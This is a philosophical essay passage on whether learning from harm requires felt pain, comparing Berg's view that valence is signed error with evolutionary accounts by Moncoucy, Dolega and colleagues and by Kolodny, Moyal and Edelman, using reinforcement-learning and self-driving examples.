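Some researchers think that learning from harm requires feeling it. *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) argues that the good or bad quality of an experience is the same thing as an error measured against a goal, just as heat is molecular motion. A learner must know whether things went better or worse than its goal required, and Berg thinks it makes no sense to separate that judgement from a feeling. On his view, even a simple reinforcement-learning program has minimal experiences while it learns, but a thermostat has none because it never learns.

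Learning needs errors with a sign, but this doesn't show that the sign has to be felt. The pole-balancing program could get an error of −0.5 by subtracting one number from another, and whether this involves a feeling, as Berg claims, is the point in dispute. A fully expected shock is also a problem for Berg's view, because it still hurts even though its TD error is 0. Berg says the experience is bad because the shock frustrates a goal, but then the feeling cannot be the TD error that drives learning.

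Another theory, proposed by Moncoucy, Dolega and colleagues in *The value of consciousness*, is that feelings evolved to give an animal a rough measure of how good or bad a situation was for its survival and reproduction. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, they think feelings then became goals in themselves, so animals now seek pleasure and relief without knowing what these are for. This could explain why an animal tries to end its pain, but it wouldn't show whether a program that predicts a penalty feels anything.

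Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, argue that a negative prediction can guide behaviour without hurting. A reflex can pull a hand from a thorn, a stored value can keep it away next time, and an error can be attributed to the action that led to the harm, all without any feeling. A self-driving car could learn to avoid danger in the same way. They suggest that pain has a different function in a brain where many actors compete for control. Each actor must bear a loss to act, and only those with a good record can keep bearing it. Someone reaching through thorns for blackberries carries on because the actor behind that plan can bear the loss, which the person feels as pain. Kolodny and colleagues predict that the brain keeps a record of each actor's confidence, separate from its predictions of reward, and that pain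 reduces that confidence. They concede that suppressing the actor responsible might work just as well, and they rely on a separate theory of consciousness to explain why bearing the loss should feel like anything. Experimenters who found such a record in an animal or a machine would still need that theory to conclude that it was in pain.
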